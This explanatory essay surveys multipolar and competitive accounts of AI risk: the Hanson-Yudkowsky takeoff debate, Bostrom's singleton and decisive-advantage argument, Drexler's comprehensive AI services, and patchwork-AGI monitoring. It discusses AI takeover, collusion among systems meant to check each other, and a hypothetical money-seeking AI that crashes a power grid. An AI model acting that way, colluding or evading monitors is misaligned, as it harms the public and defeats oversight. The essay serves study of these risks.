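# The return of multipolar and economic-competition pictures of AI risk after 2019

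## One superintelligent agent or many competing machines

People who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly worked with one of two pictures of the future. In the single-agent picture, one AI system becomes so much more capable than everyone else that its goals decide what happens to the world. In the competitive picture, power stays spread among many AI systems, companies and states, none of which can dictate to the rest. The danger comes from what competition pushes them all to do. Several writers described the competitive picture in some detail in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the field then turned to the single-agent picture, but the competitive one has returned since 2019.

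A future is *unipolar* if one power dominates and *multipolar* if several powers have comparable weight. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on a forum for AI safety researchers, define a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite outcome is usually called a *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. That agency could be a machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or perhaps even a moral code, if enough people followed it and enforced it on the others. A singleton can contain any amount of variety and disagreement, as long as it has no rival.

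Bostrom did not think singletons were inherently bad. A singleton could stop arms races and other contests that independent powers cannot stop by themselves. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, accept its emigrants or offer a better example, as other states can when one state among many goes wrong.

An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. In the strict version, the agent has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. Plenty of capable software, such as a translation program that only turns sentences into other sentences, is not an agent in this sense. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) had borrowed a model of idealised human decision-makers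 and assumed that advanced AI would fit it.

*Alignment* usually means the match between what an AI system does and what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also apply the word to economies and states, calling them aligned to the degree that they satisfy human wants. In this sense, an economy could become misaligned even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked.

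### Three early authors, and why attention moved

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *Robot* (1999), he described fully automated companies competing with one another while people lived in retirement on the taxes the companies paid.

The engineer Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes automated engineering and molecular machines, including replicators, which build copies of themselves from available materials. It also describes the race between states to get both technologies. In 1988, Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed running large computer systems as markets in which programs buy and sell services.

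Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, before becoming an economist, according to his author profile at *Reason*. In a 1994 essay and his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagined an economy of emulations, or ems. An em is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, and anyone with the hardware can copy it.

An older idea drew attention away from these futures. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. If it happens quickly and inside one system, markets, wages and the balance between states hardly matter, because that system's goals determine the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who in 2000 founded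 what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew this conclusion and built a research programme around working out how to give such a system safe goals before anyone builds it.

The single-agent research programme was probably appealing partly because a mathematician can reason about one mind with one set of goals, but not about a world economy full of machines. Timing was another reason, since a sudden takeover, if it came first, would prevent the slower problems from ever developing.

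### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog they then shared about whether one project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for this sudden growth.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps each improvement to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

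Douglas Engelbart's work in the 1960s was a near precedent. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to pursue the idea. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson thought the team failed because it lacked the thousands of small insights that useful tools require, rather than just a few key ones. In his view, a large community of builders and users accumulates these small insights, and no closed team can supply them.

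Hanson also draws on a longer historical record in *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement of his argument. He counts three occasions when growth sped up suddenly and stayed faster: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Dozens of other factors had no such effect. He attributes the three jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and adds that the gains spread more evenly with each jump. On this account, a new ability, even a machine's ability to redesign its own mind, is unlikely to cause a fourth jump by itself, and even less likely to give one project all the gains.

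Yudkowsky thought we should look at the process that makes improvements, and whether it can itself improve, rather than at this record. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but genes seldom changed how selection works; cells and sexual reproduction were rare exceptions. Human brains produced science, but science has not redesigned the brain. In both cases, a nearly fixed process made better and better products. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be different, he argued, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

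*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares two simple models of AI improvement. Let y be a system's capability and m a constant. If an outside researcher of fixed ability improves the system, then dy/dt = m, and capability grows linearly, as y = mt. If the system's own capability drives the improvement, then dy/dt = my, and capability grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1. The first case is like spending the interest on a bond, and the second is like reinvesting it. A real AI would have a chain of such loops, and Yudkowsky expected the chain either to stall or to accelerate sharply. Growth at a pace people could comfortably follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which seemed improbable to him.

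A reader replied under the post that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish a fast curve from a slow one. That is correct, and Yudkowsky did not claim to predict the curve in numbers. He relied on evolution for the rest of the argument. Roughly constant selection had turned an ape's brain into a human one without each further step taking longer than the last, which suggests that returns do not fall off sharply below the human level. Yudkowsky also saw nothing special about that level, since human thinking has so many obvious flaws.

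Hanson answered that being able to see that a car's bumper is too heavy does not mean knowing how to build a car. Real economies contain many loops in which one thing speeds up another, and they usually add up to steady exponential growth because so much else slows them down. He also estimated that a system that starts out weaker than one person and ends up stronger than a world of billions has to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would happen in about a week. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had misread him. He allowed some years to reach the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and said that the argument would still hold even if the leap took two years.

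Much of this disagreement depends on what Hanson calls *lumpiness*, the extent to which progress arrives in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insight, so a small group could get far ahead by understanding something the others had missed. Hanson held that a capable mind needs a great deal of content, which leaks and gets sold and copied. Both were guessing about machines that did not exist, and neither had much evidence. Hanson relied on three growth spurts, evidence he himself calls weak, and Yudkowsky relied on a strength of feedback that no one had measured. But lumpiness is a property of how people build AI, so experience could provide evidence about it.

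### Bostrom's case for a decisive lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest statement of the single-agent picture. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort and skill applied to improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in intelligence increases optimization power, so growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

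Competing projects in past technology races were often a few months or a few years apart. If going from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes days, a project with a lead of a few months finishes before anyone else has started that transition. It then holds what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. If the transition takes decades, the others have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader knows.

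The United States alone had nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom argued that a machine in the lead might not show the same restraint, because governments are cautious, divided and answerable to people who may object, whereas a machine pursuing a single goal need not be.

The argument for a single dominant agent depends heavily on a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, political and economic competition among many actors shapes the outcome more than any one agent does. There would be many chances to influence events but no single point from which to control them.

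### The competitive picture in Bostrom's own work

Bostrom had been worrying about that kind of world for more than a decade. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is a "bang", a sudden disaster. Bostrom put the erosion of human values by evolutionary competition among the "whimpers", in which a civilisation goes on developing while the things people value slowly disappear from it. This would take a long time, but he thought early choices might start a process no one could later stop.

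*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes the mechanism in a scenario where emulations can buy mental skills from specialists. An emulation might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module that makes its decisions. Emulations that keep doing their own thinking produce less and lose ground. Standard modules work together better, so the pressure to adopt them spreads. The result might be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but competition removes play, love and art and leaves only drudgery. The losers may survive while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing.

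Bostrom considered taxing the outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy their lives. But a single country that adopted such a policy would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would then act between countries. He concluded that only a singleton could sustain the policy. He therefore used the competitive picture partly as a reason to want a unipolar world, provided it was a good one.

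Bostrom's 2014 book repeats the description of the uninhabited society almost word for word and adds the phrase "a Disneyland with no children". The passage appears in a chapter on multipolar outcomes, one of the book's fifteen chapters. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post by someone still partway through the book, singled out the passage and compared it with Hanson's economy of emulations.

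### The return

The main texts of the return, in order of date:

- **January 2019:** Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence*. General intelligence as a growing collection of task-focused services.
- **February 2019:** Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Dangers that come from the situation actors are in, with no villain and no faulty machine.
- **March 2019:** Paul Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like*. AI serves goals that are easy to measure, and people slowly lose the ability to steer.
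- **March 2021:** Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Automated companies trade with each other until they no longer need people.
- **March 2023:** Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Competition between developers selects for selfish machines.
- **June 2023:** Critch and Stuart Russell, *TASRA*. A classification of society-wide AI risks, including those for which no single actor is responsible.
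- **January 2025:** Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions stop serving people once they stop depending on them.

One question is whether these authors took their ideas from Moravec, Hanson and the younger Drexler or arrived at them independently. People asked this early on. In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Drexler's report and asked whether anyone had made the case before. Many readers named Hanson, though Alexander thought the match was only partial. The other question is whether events have since proved the early authors right, and for the reasons they gave, on points where the single-agent picture led people to expect something else.

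## General intelligence as a market of services

Miller and Drexler's proposal in *Markets and Computation* (1988) began with a problem in programming. As programs grew, one part would change data that another part relied on, causing errors. Programmers responded by dividing programs into *objects*, modules that keep their data private and communicate by sending messages. Miller and Drexler observed that this amounted to reinventing property rights, but only for data. The operating system still allocated memory and processor time by fixed rules, much as a central planner would. Under one common rule, every running process gets an equal turn on the processor, so a process can take more than its share by launching copies of itself.

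They proposed that objects should own memory and processor time too, and trade them. They called this system *agoric*, from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place. Whoever owns the machine charges objects for using it. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves, perhaps adding a royalty for its programmer, and the user at the end of the chain pays the total. If that user also owns the machine and the software, the money circulates, but the prices still show which resources are scarce.

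### Buying a lookup table

Suppose a program needs a lookup table, which stores entries and finds the right one when given a key, as a phone book does. Programmers know many ways to build one. Some use more memory and others more processor time, so the best choice depends on how the program will use the table and on what memory and processing cost at the time. Ordinarily a programmer makes this choice once, in advance. In an agoric system, the purchase might go like this:

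1. The program sends a request to an agent that specialises in lookup tables, as someone looking for a house might go to an estate agent. The request can include a hint, for instance that the program will look up entries in random order.
2. The agent supplies a trial table that records how the program actually uses it. Once a pattern is clear, the agent switches to a better design, and the program carries on as before.
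3. The table rents memory and bids for processor time at auction. It recovers these costs by charging the program, which charges its own customers.
4. If memory becomes more expensive, the agent can switch to a design that uses less of it. If someone invents a better table, the seller can pay agents to test it. A program can therefore end up with a table that did not exist when the program started running.

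Prices also settle smaller questions, such as whether to store the result of a long calculation or redo it each time. Let s be the cost of storing the result for an hour, r the expected number of requests per hour, and c the cost of one recalculation. Storing is cheaper when s < rc. When memory prices rise, fewer results meet this condition, and the least valuable are deleted without any central instruction. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) describes the auctions for processor time and the negotiations over storage.

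There was some evidence that simple programs could trade. In laboratory auctions, people who could only bid and accept soon reached the prices that economic theory considers best, and Spencer Star had got similar efficiency from programs with simple decision rules. But these markets traded identical tokens, while services vary in quality. To deal with this, Miller and Drexler relied on reputation. A program with a bad reputation can easily change its name, so they expected buyers to look for good reputations instead of trying to avoid bad ones. A newcomer without a reputation could post a cash bond.

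They expected small objects to cluster into firms rather than all trade with one another. The economist Ronald Coase had asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. One answer is that trading takes work, such as finding a partner, negotiating, keeping accounts and deciding whom to trust, and people inside a firm avoid most of it. For the same reason, objects would form "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The size of those islands is close to what Drexler and his critics disagreed about thirty years later.

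Miller and Drexler also thought that such a market would itself be intelligent. An examiner judges a person's intelligence by how many of a set of tasks the person can do, and how quickly and efficiently. By the same test, a society is more intelligent than any of its members, since no individual could match even the computer industry. Yet a society as a whole typically has no goals, and intelligence in this sense does not require a will or consciousness.

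### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler's 2019 report began as a series of documents that circulated among AI safety researchers from 2016 to 2018. Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, reads it as an extension of the agoric vision. The report's model, *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), treats general intelligence as a growing collection of task-focused services, including the service of building new ones. Drexler accepted that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described was possible, but expected it to happen across a whole research industry rather than inside one machine.

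The argument starts by dividing AI research into tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for good network designs and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and nobody needs to be good at all of them. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these, and developers can automate them one by one. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better network designs and better training rules, although people still had to define what the search should cover. Each newly automated task speeds up the remaining work, including automating the next task. Eventually this loop could run with very little human labour and produce superhuman services of every kind. No system in the loop has to rewrite itself, because one set of tools builds the next.

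The first half of this is hard to reject, since anyone who thinks AI will automate all human work has to include AI research. It is less certain that developers would keep the pieces separate. Drexler thought that combining a whole research industry into one agent would add engineering problems and produce nothing that separate tools could not. He also noted that in the usual takeover story, the machine becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good enough at everything else to seize power. At that stage its developers already have a very valuable research tool, and he expected them to use it on particular research jobs instead of isolating it and letting it remake itself.

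These are claims about what developers will find worthwhile, and they could be wrong. Drexler also meant CAIS partly as advice about how to develop AI safely, which makes the model harder to test. If a company built a unified, self-modifying agent, that would be evidence against CAIS as a description of how AI develops, but it wouldn't show that the advice was bad.

In Drexler's picture, a collection of narrow services can be general as long as it can keep adding services for new tasks. He imagined all possible tasks laid out in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a patch of it like a tile. Neural networks already represent sentences, pictures and products as long lists of numbers, with similar items near each other. Alibaba was using this method to match products to customers on a scale of billions. A system could match a new task to the nearest service in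 the same way. If no service covers the task, a slower and more resource-intensive service trains a new one, with services that do AI research as a further backup.

### Learning, competence and translation

Good and Bostrom both defined superintelligence by comparing a machine with the most capable human adults. Drexler thought this confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. A drug that stopped an expert from forming new memories would leave the expertise intact. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system, freeze it and release copies that learn nothing more.

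Self-driving cars show the advantage. If N cars send their driving records to one centre, the centre gathers experience N times as fast as a single car. It can then train a better driving system, test it, and send it to the whole fleet.

Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and stops. To do this well it would need to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, so its developers have good reason to give it as much knowledge as they can. But this knowledge does not give it aims of its own. Google had trained one system on twelve language pairs without using more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than a system for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network, whatever the language, so a system could use some grasp of meaning to do a very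 narrow job. Nobody had needed to write a formal definition of translation, because the training data, the scoring and the limits on computing time had defined the task well enough.

This was also a reply to Bostrom's well-known argument that an AI with almost any long-term goal has reason to protect itself, gather resources and become more intelligent, since these things help with most goals. Drexler said the argument applies only to goals that extend far into the future, whereas a task like translating a sentence is over once the sentence is translated. He wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because thinking about anything but the task wastes computing time, and developers who want an efficient product will train that waste away.

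Drexler allowed that people would want agents and that services would build them. But he saw agents as products of AI development, which could proceed without them. He expected that by the time anyone could build a dangerous agent, people would probably already have superhuman services they could use to prepare.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose review Hanson quotes, was not convinced that learning and competence would stay so separate. A system can keep learning or planning after its release if it has a memory to write to, or if it learned how to learn during training. A translation system does not need to do this, but an assistant that works on one project for weeks probably does, and it would be much less like the fixed, well-tested product that Drexler described.

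### When others are just as capable

What "superintelligent" implies also depends on whether there is one dominant system or many strong ones. Bostrom lists several *superpowers* that a superintelligence might have, including hacking, strategic planning and developing new technology. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if it greatly exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in that area, so at most one agent can have each. Drexler introduced the word *supercapability* for an ability that is enormous by present standards, no matter who else has it. A modern navy, for example, could have destroyed any fleet of 1800, but it cannot rule the oceans while other countries have modern navies too.

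In Drexler's account, supercapabilities follow from superintelligence, while superpowers also require one party to be far ahead of everyone else. He allowed that a leading developer could open such a gap if it had private tools that kept improving each other. CAIS therefore removes the self-modifying agent from Bostrom's account of a decisive lead, but a company or state could still gain one.

### Competition as a safeguard

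Bostrom had used a market in mental modules to show how competition could destroy what people value, but Drexler mostly saw competition as protection. Several services can propose solutions to a problem while others criticise them, just as engineers already seek independent reviews and pay testers to attack their designs. He thought people could use even untrustworthy superintelligent systems this way, by having them check one another.

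An obvious worry is that the systems would collude. Drexler answered that collusion is easiest for a few similar participants who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder for a large, varied group whose members each answer once, remember nothing of earlier rounds and know little about the others' situation, and harder still if a single defector can spoil the plan, as one honest critic can by exposing a false answer. Developers have reasons besides preventing collusion to arrange systems this way, because comparing different proposals improves the result.

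A lot depends on how varied the systems are. A company that runs ten thousand copies of one model has as many systems as Drexler asked for, but they are as similar as possible.

Drexler also thought that competition would give leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, and he proposed superhuman security services to contain any dangerous agents. But he did not present CAIS as safe. His report concedes several risks:

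- Building agents is one of the services, so someone could order a dangerous, self-modifying one. Drexler thought this likely unless others actively prevented it.
- People who want to do harm would have better tools.
- A service that helps one person can cost another a business, a job, privacy or military security, with no malice involved.
- AI could please the people it harms, as addictive games and comfortable filter bubbles already do.
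- Services that interact could begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

He added that people might deliberately build systems with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible. One of his examples is a system with internet access that aims to move money into certain accounts. It could bet that a price will fall, then plant false news or crash a power grid to make sure it does. Each service it uses might be narrow and well behaved.

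### What the critics said

Shah agreed that services would probably come before a unified agent, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he doubted they would stay ahead. In computer vision, and then in language, researchers had got better results from *end-to-end training*, in which one network learns a whole job from raw input to final output, than from assembling parts that people had designed. Once someone could build a single general agent, Shah expected it to outperform CAIS at most tasks.

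In his report, Drexler accepted that end-to-end training works well within a task, but a general system has many tasks. He could not see how one training process would best teach a system both to drive well and to make witty conversation. He also thought that separate parts could learn from better examples. Children seldom chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on roads would see few cases, while a model of human behaviour could learn this behaviour from playgrounds. Large networks even divide up work by themselves. In one translation system, thousands of small "expert" networks came to specialise in different features of text.

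Language models have since shown that Drexler underestimated how many tasks one training process can prepare a system for. Learning to predict text prepared a single system to converse, translate and write software. The specialised experts inside some of these models support his view of efficiency more than his hopes about safety, because nobody chose the boundaries between them or can easily inspect what passes across them.

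That is close to an objection from Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He uses the essay he was writing as an example of a task that does not split into separate services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass all this to a service for writing essays.

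Ngo did not object to modules as such, but he did not think they made a system safe. The brain has parts too, and calling each lobe a service would not make the person safe. He doubted that modules with roles people can understand would perform as well as modules a system had learned for itself. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services need those faculties too, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

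Ngo argued that an overseer coordinating the services would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods to be able to combine modules for any new task. If it had goals, it could use the modules to pursue them. Drexler's model treats coordination as another service, which he would also divide into limited tasks. Ngo expected this reply and concluded that the real disagreement was about how much this division would reduce efficiency. Neither of them had a way to measure that reduction in 2019.

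Ngo still agreed with Drexler that AI services could plausibly replace people in most difficult mental work well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He also imagined a company that no longer needs its chief executive, who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. The services might then merge into one system with an aim such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

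A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody runs medical research as one task. Some services would model cells, others would design experiments or review competing proposals, and people would approve trials on patients, as the law already requires. Peter McCluskey pointed out that these checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with an agent working without them. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would be a strong reason to choose the agent, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. Many people would die during a delay of months, so even people with good intentions would be tempted to use the agent.

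Hanson thought these critics were really arguing about lumpiness. In his debate with Yudkowsky he had asked whether innovations come in large lumps, and now he asked whether tasks do. Everyone involved agreed that it is easier to watch what passes between services than what happens inside them. But the critics expected some services to become so large that splitting them would waste a lot of effort and that they would be frightening if they had the wrong aims.

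Economists have studied a similar question about companies. Most scholars today do not think that unregulated firms would grow into the single monopolist per industry that Marx and Engels expected. A firm does better to make something itself when the work must be closely coordinated with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. Hanson suspected that people overestimate how large and unstructured AI systems will be, as they once did with firms. If large AI companies are the danger, he suggested removing what favours them now, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

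Comparing AI services to human firms is useful, but it does not show how large those services will be. Human firms stay small partly because managers can keep track of only so much and employees have interests of their own. Software may not have the same limits.

### Economies of AI agents

By 2025, researchers could study real agents, AI systems that use software tools and pass requests to one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the economy that such agents might form. They call it a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. It can arise by design or by accident, and it is more or less *permeable* depending on how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They think the world is heading for a large, permeable sandbox economy that nobody planned.

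Their examples would fit easily into the agoric papers. A robot pays a second robot, which is closer to a job, to do it, and the second robot pays an online agent for information on whether the price is fair. Two personal assistants want the same holiday flat for their users. One gives way in return for payment and later spends the money on something its user cares about more. When one agent answers a request with help from three others, the payment passes back along the chain, much as royalties did in the 1988 design.

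Miller and Drexler had written mostly about how such markets would put resources to good use, while Tomašev and colleagues also discuss how they could go wrong. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs set off a collapse in share prices faster than people could respond. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy if their markets are closely connected to it. Unequal ability among agents is another problem. In early experiments, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and agents that bargain thousands of times a day could turn a small advantage into a large one.

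One remedy they consider is to give every user the same amount of a special currency and let the agents bid for shared resources, such as computing power. But they admit that a more capable agent would probably bid more skilfully too. They would also like to keep the agents' economy partly sealed off from the human one. Many companies and governments would have to agree on this, since none of them alone controls how separate the two economies are.

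Much the same group wrote a second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which names Drexler's model as a precedent. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do. Its *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that such a network of agents may reach this level of ability before any single agent does. To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first then combines the results.

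They argue mainly from cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough, and a market of specialists grows up around them. Shared communication standards let these specialists find and hire each other. They also note that single agents were still unreliable on long tasks, and put the limit for most models at under three hours of software work. By late 2026, however, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument from cost does not depend on such limits, but it must assume that specialists stay cheaper as general models fall in price.

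Unlike Drexler's CAIS, in which developers deliberately design, test and connect services, a patchwork could form without anyone intending it. This could happen, perhaps, when someone releases a better program for dividing up tasks, and people might not notice at once. A patchwork could even include people. Miller and Drexler suggested in 1988 that programs might hire humans for problems that need human knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if it set its own objectives and gave people only narrow jobs. The last risk on Drexler's list is that services might behave like an agent nobody designed, and Tomašev and colleagues make this risk the centre of their paper.

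Their account also weakens Drexler's answer on collusion. They say that AI agents have advantages over human organisations because the agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model, which reduces conflict among them. One coordinating agent could deal directly with every other, without layers of managers. Similarity and easy communication make a group more capable, but Drexler wanted to avoid both in systems that are supposed to check each other.

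The same advantages affect Hanson's comparison with firms. Shared standards favour many small specialists by making it cheaper to buy services from outside, but fast communication and identical copies favour large organisations because they make internal work cheaper to coordinate. Coase's reasoning does not determine which effect will be stronger.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for such a network: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They would watch for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They would also keep agents away from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check outputs before they take effect. These restrictions would remove much of the speed and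 low cost that make agents attractive.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork hypothesis and points to the same gap in current practice: developers can verify every agent separately and still not know what the agents will do together. It proposes monitoring that could detect general ability whether it appears in one system or across many, and calls for incentives so that complying with safety certification does not put participants at a disadvantage.

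## Copied workers and falling wages

Copying software costs almost nothing, so in a market of AI services one good translator or programmer could serve every customer. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to pay if people could copy workers just as easily. He began with the possibility that we learn to copy minds before we learn to design them. Scientists who could model single brain cells might be able to build an em, which Hanson then called an upload, without understanding how a whole brain thinks. He compared this to moving a program onto a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

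### A lawyer who can copy herself

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would have to find its own work. Unless she has strong feelings about having a double, she will probably agree if the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what contract lawyers earn. When they earn a lot, the copy does not need a sponsor, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its fees.

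An em who reasons this way will keep copying herself until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest wage she would accept for a copy. Wages would fall even if most ems refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones can fill the whole market, as long as there are enough of them that they cannot agree to hold out for higher pay. In the end, there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of the new ones are copies of one person.

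Occupations without a trained em would not be safe for long, because lenders would fund copies to learn any job that paid enough to cover the cost of learning it. Hanson expected work that needs a human body to last longer, and thought janitors would be safer than programmers.

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people live near subsistence, the minimum they need to survive. Rich countries have escaped this for two centuries because their economies have grown faster than their populations. Raising and training a new worker takes about twenty years, which has helped keep population growth slower than economic growth. But a copied em is ready to work at once, so the number of workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

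### What an hour of work would cost

Hanson summarised the result as a rule about wages in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a job falls to the sum of three costs: the hardware that runs one em, the cost of training an em for the job divided among all the trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. As an hourly wage, this is roughly

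w = h + T/(N × H) + p

where h is the cost of hardware for an hour, T is the cost of training, N is the number of copies, H is the number of hours each copy works, and p is the premium that draws in a competitor.

Suppose an em's hardware costs $1 an hour and its training costs $10 million. If 100,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, for a total of 200 million hours, training adds only 5 cents to each hour. The wage is about $1.05 plus any premium. A single em working 2,000 hours would have to charge $5,000 an hour to recover its training cost. With enough copies, even long training barely affects pay, so a surgeon costs about as much to hire as a clerk if both run on the same hardware.

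An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer for the whole day, so each hour of work uses three hours of hardware. An employer could instead start a rested copy each morning and end it after its shift, for a third of the hardware cost. Hanson expected most em workers to be short-lived copies of this kind. The $1.05 wage in the example leaves nothing for rest and is far below what a human needs for food and housing. A minimum wage law could raise it, but Hanson thought that places with such laws would lose business to places without them, and that employers would be tempted to hide copies.

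The premium matters most when only one em has a skill. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their own numbers to keep their prices up, just as a software company can charge far more for a copy than it costs to make. A second family with the same skill would bring the price down.

### Which minds get copied

As pay falls, ems who want comfort or free time stop making copies, while those who value life even when it is hard keep making them. Soon most ems descend from the few people who were willing to work for the least. Lenders speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay their loans. Unlike children, copies also inherit their original's values almost exactly.

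Hanson expected selection to favour ems who earned the highest long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies, skills and rest, rather than to make ems as poor as possible. An em who made copies just for pleasure would lose out. But ems would give up any luxury that did not pay for itself. They would also care less about dying. If a copy is likely to run out of money and lose its computer, an em who sees this as losing a day's memories will take profitable risks that others refuse.

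In *The Age of Em*, most ems work in beautiful virtual offices, since simulating the surroundings takes far less computing power than running a brain. Hanson asked readers to consider how this life would look to the ems before rejecting it. In a book review, Scott Alexander replied that the ems would be content because the economy had selected for people who are content to work all day, which gives people today little reason to abandon their own values.

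Alexander also thought that Hanson underestimated how far employers could alter em minds. Hanson allowed small adjustments, such as reducing ems' interest in sex. Alexander argued that an employer could just as well imitate a stimulant drug in the parts of the brain that control attention, or take control of an em's feelings of reward, so that the em never wanted to think about anything except the task. This would destroy much of the worker's mind without replacing any part of it with the rented modules that Bostrom described.

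### Lower wages in a richer world

Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. Both can happen because people also earn income from what they own. Suppose output rises tenfold while the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) falls from 60% to 5%. The table compares two households that each start with an income of 100, with total output set at 1 before the change.

| | Before | After |
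|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 10 |
| Income from labour | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Income from capital | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Household living only on wages | 100 | 83 |
| Household with 90% wages, 10% capital income | 100 | 313 |

The first household loses a sixth of its income even though the economy is ten times as rich. The second household's wages fall just as much, but its income more than triples if it keeps its share of all capital. That share will shrink if the household spends its dividends while other owners reinvest theirs.

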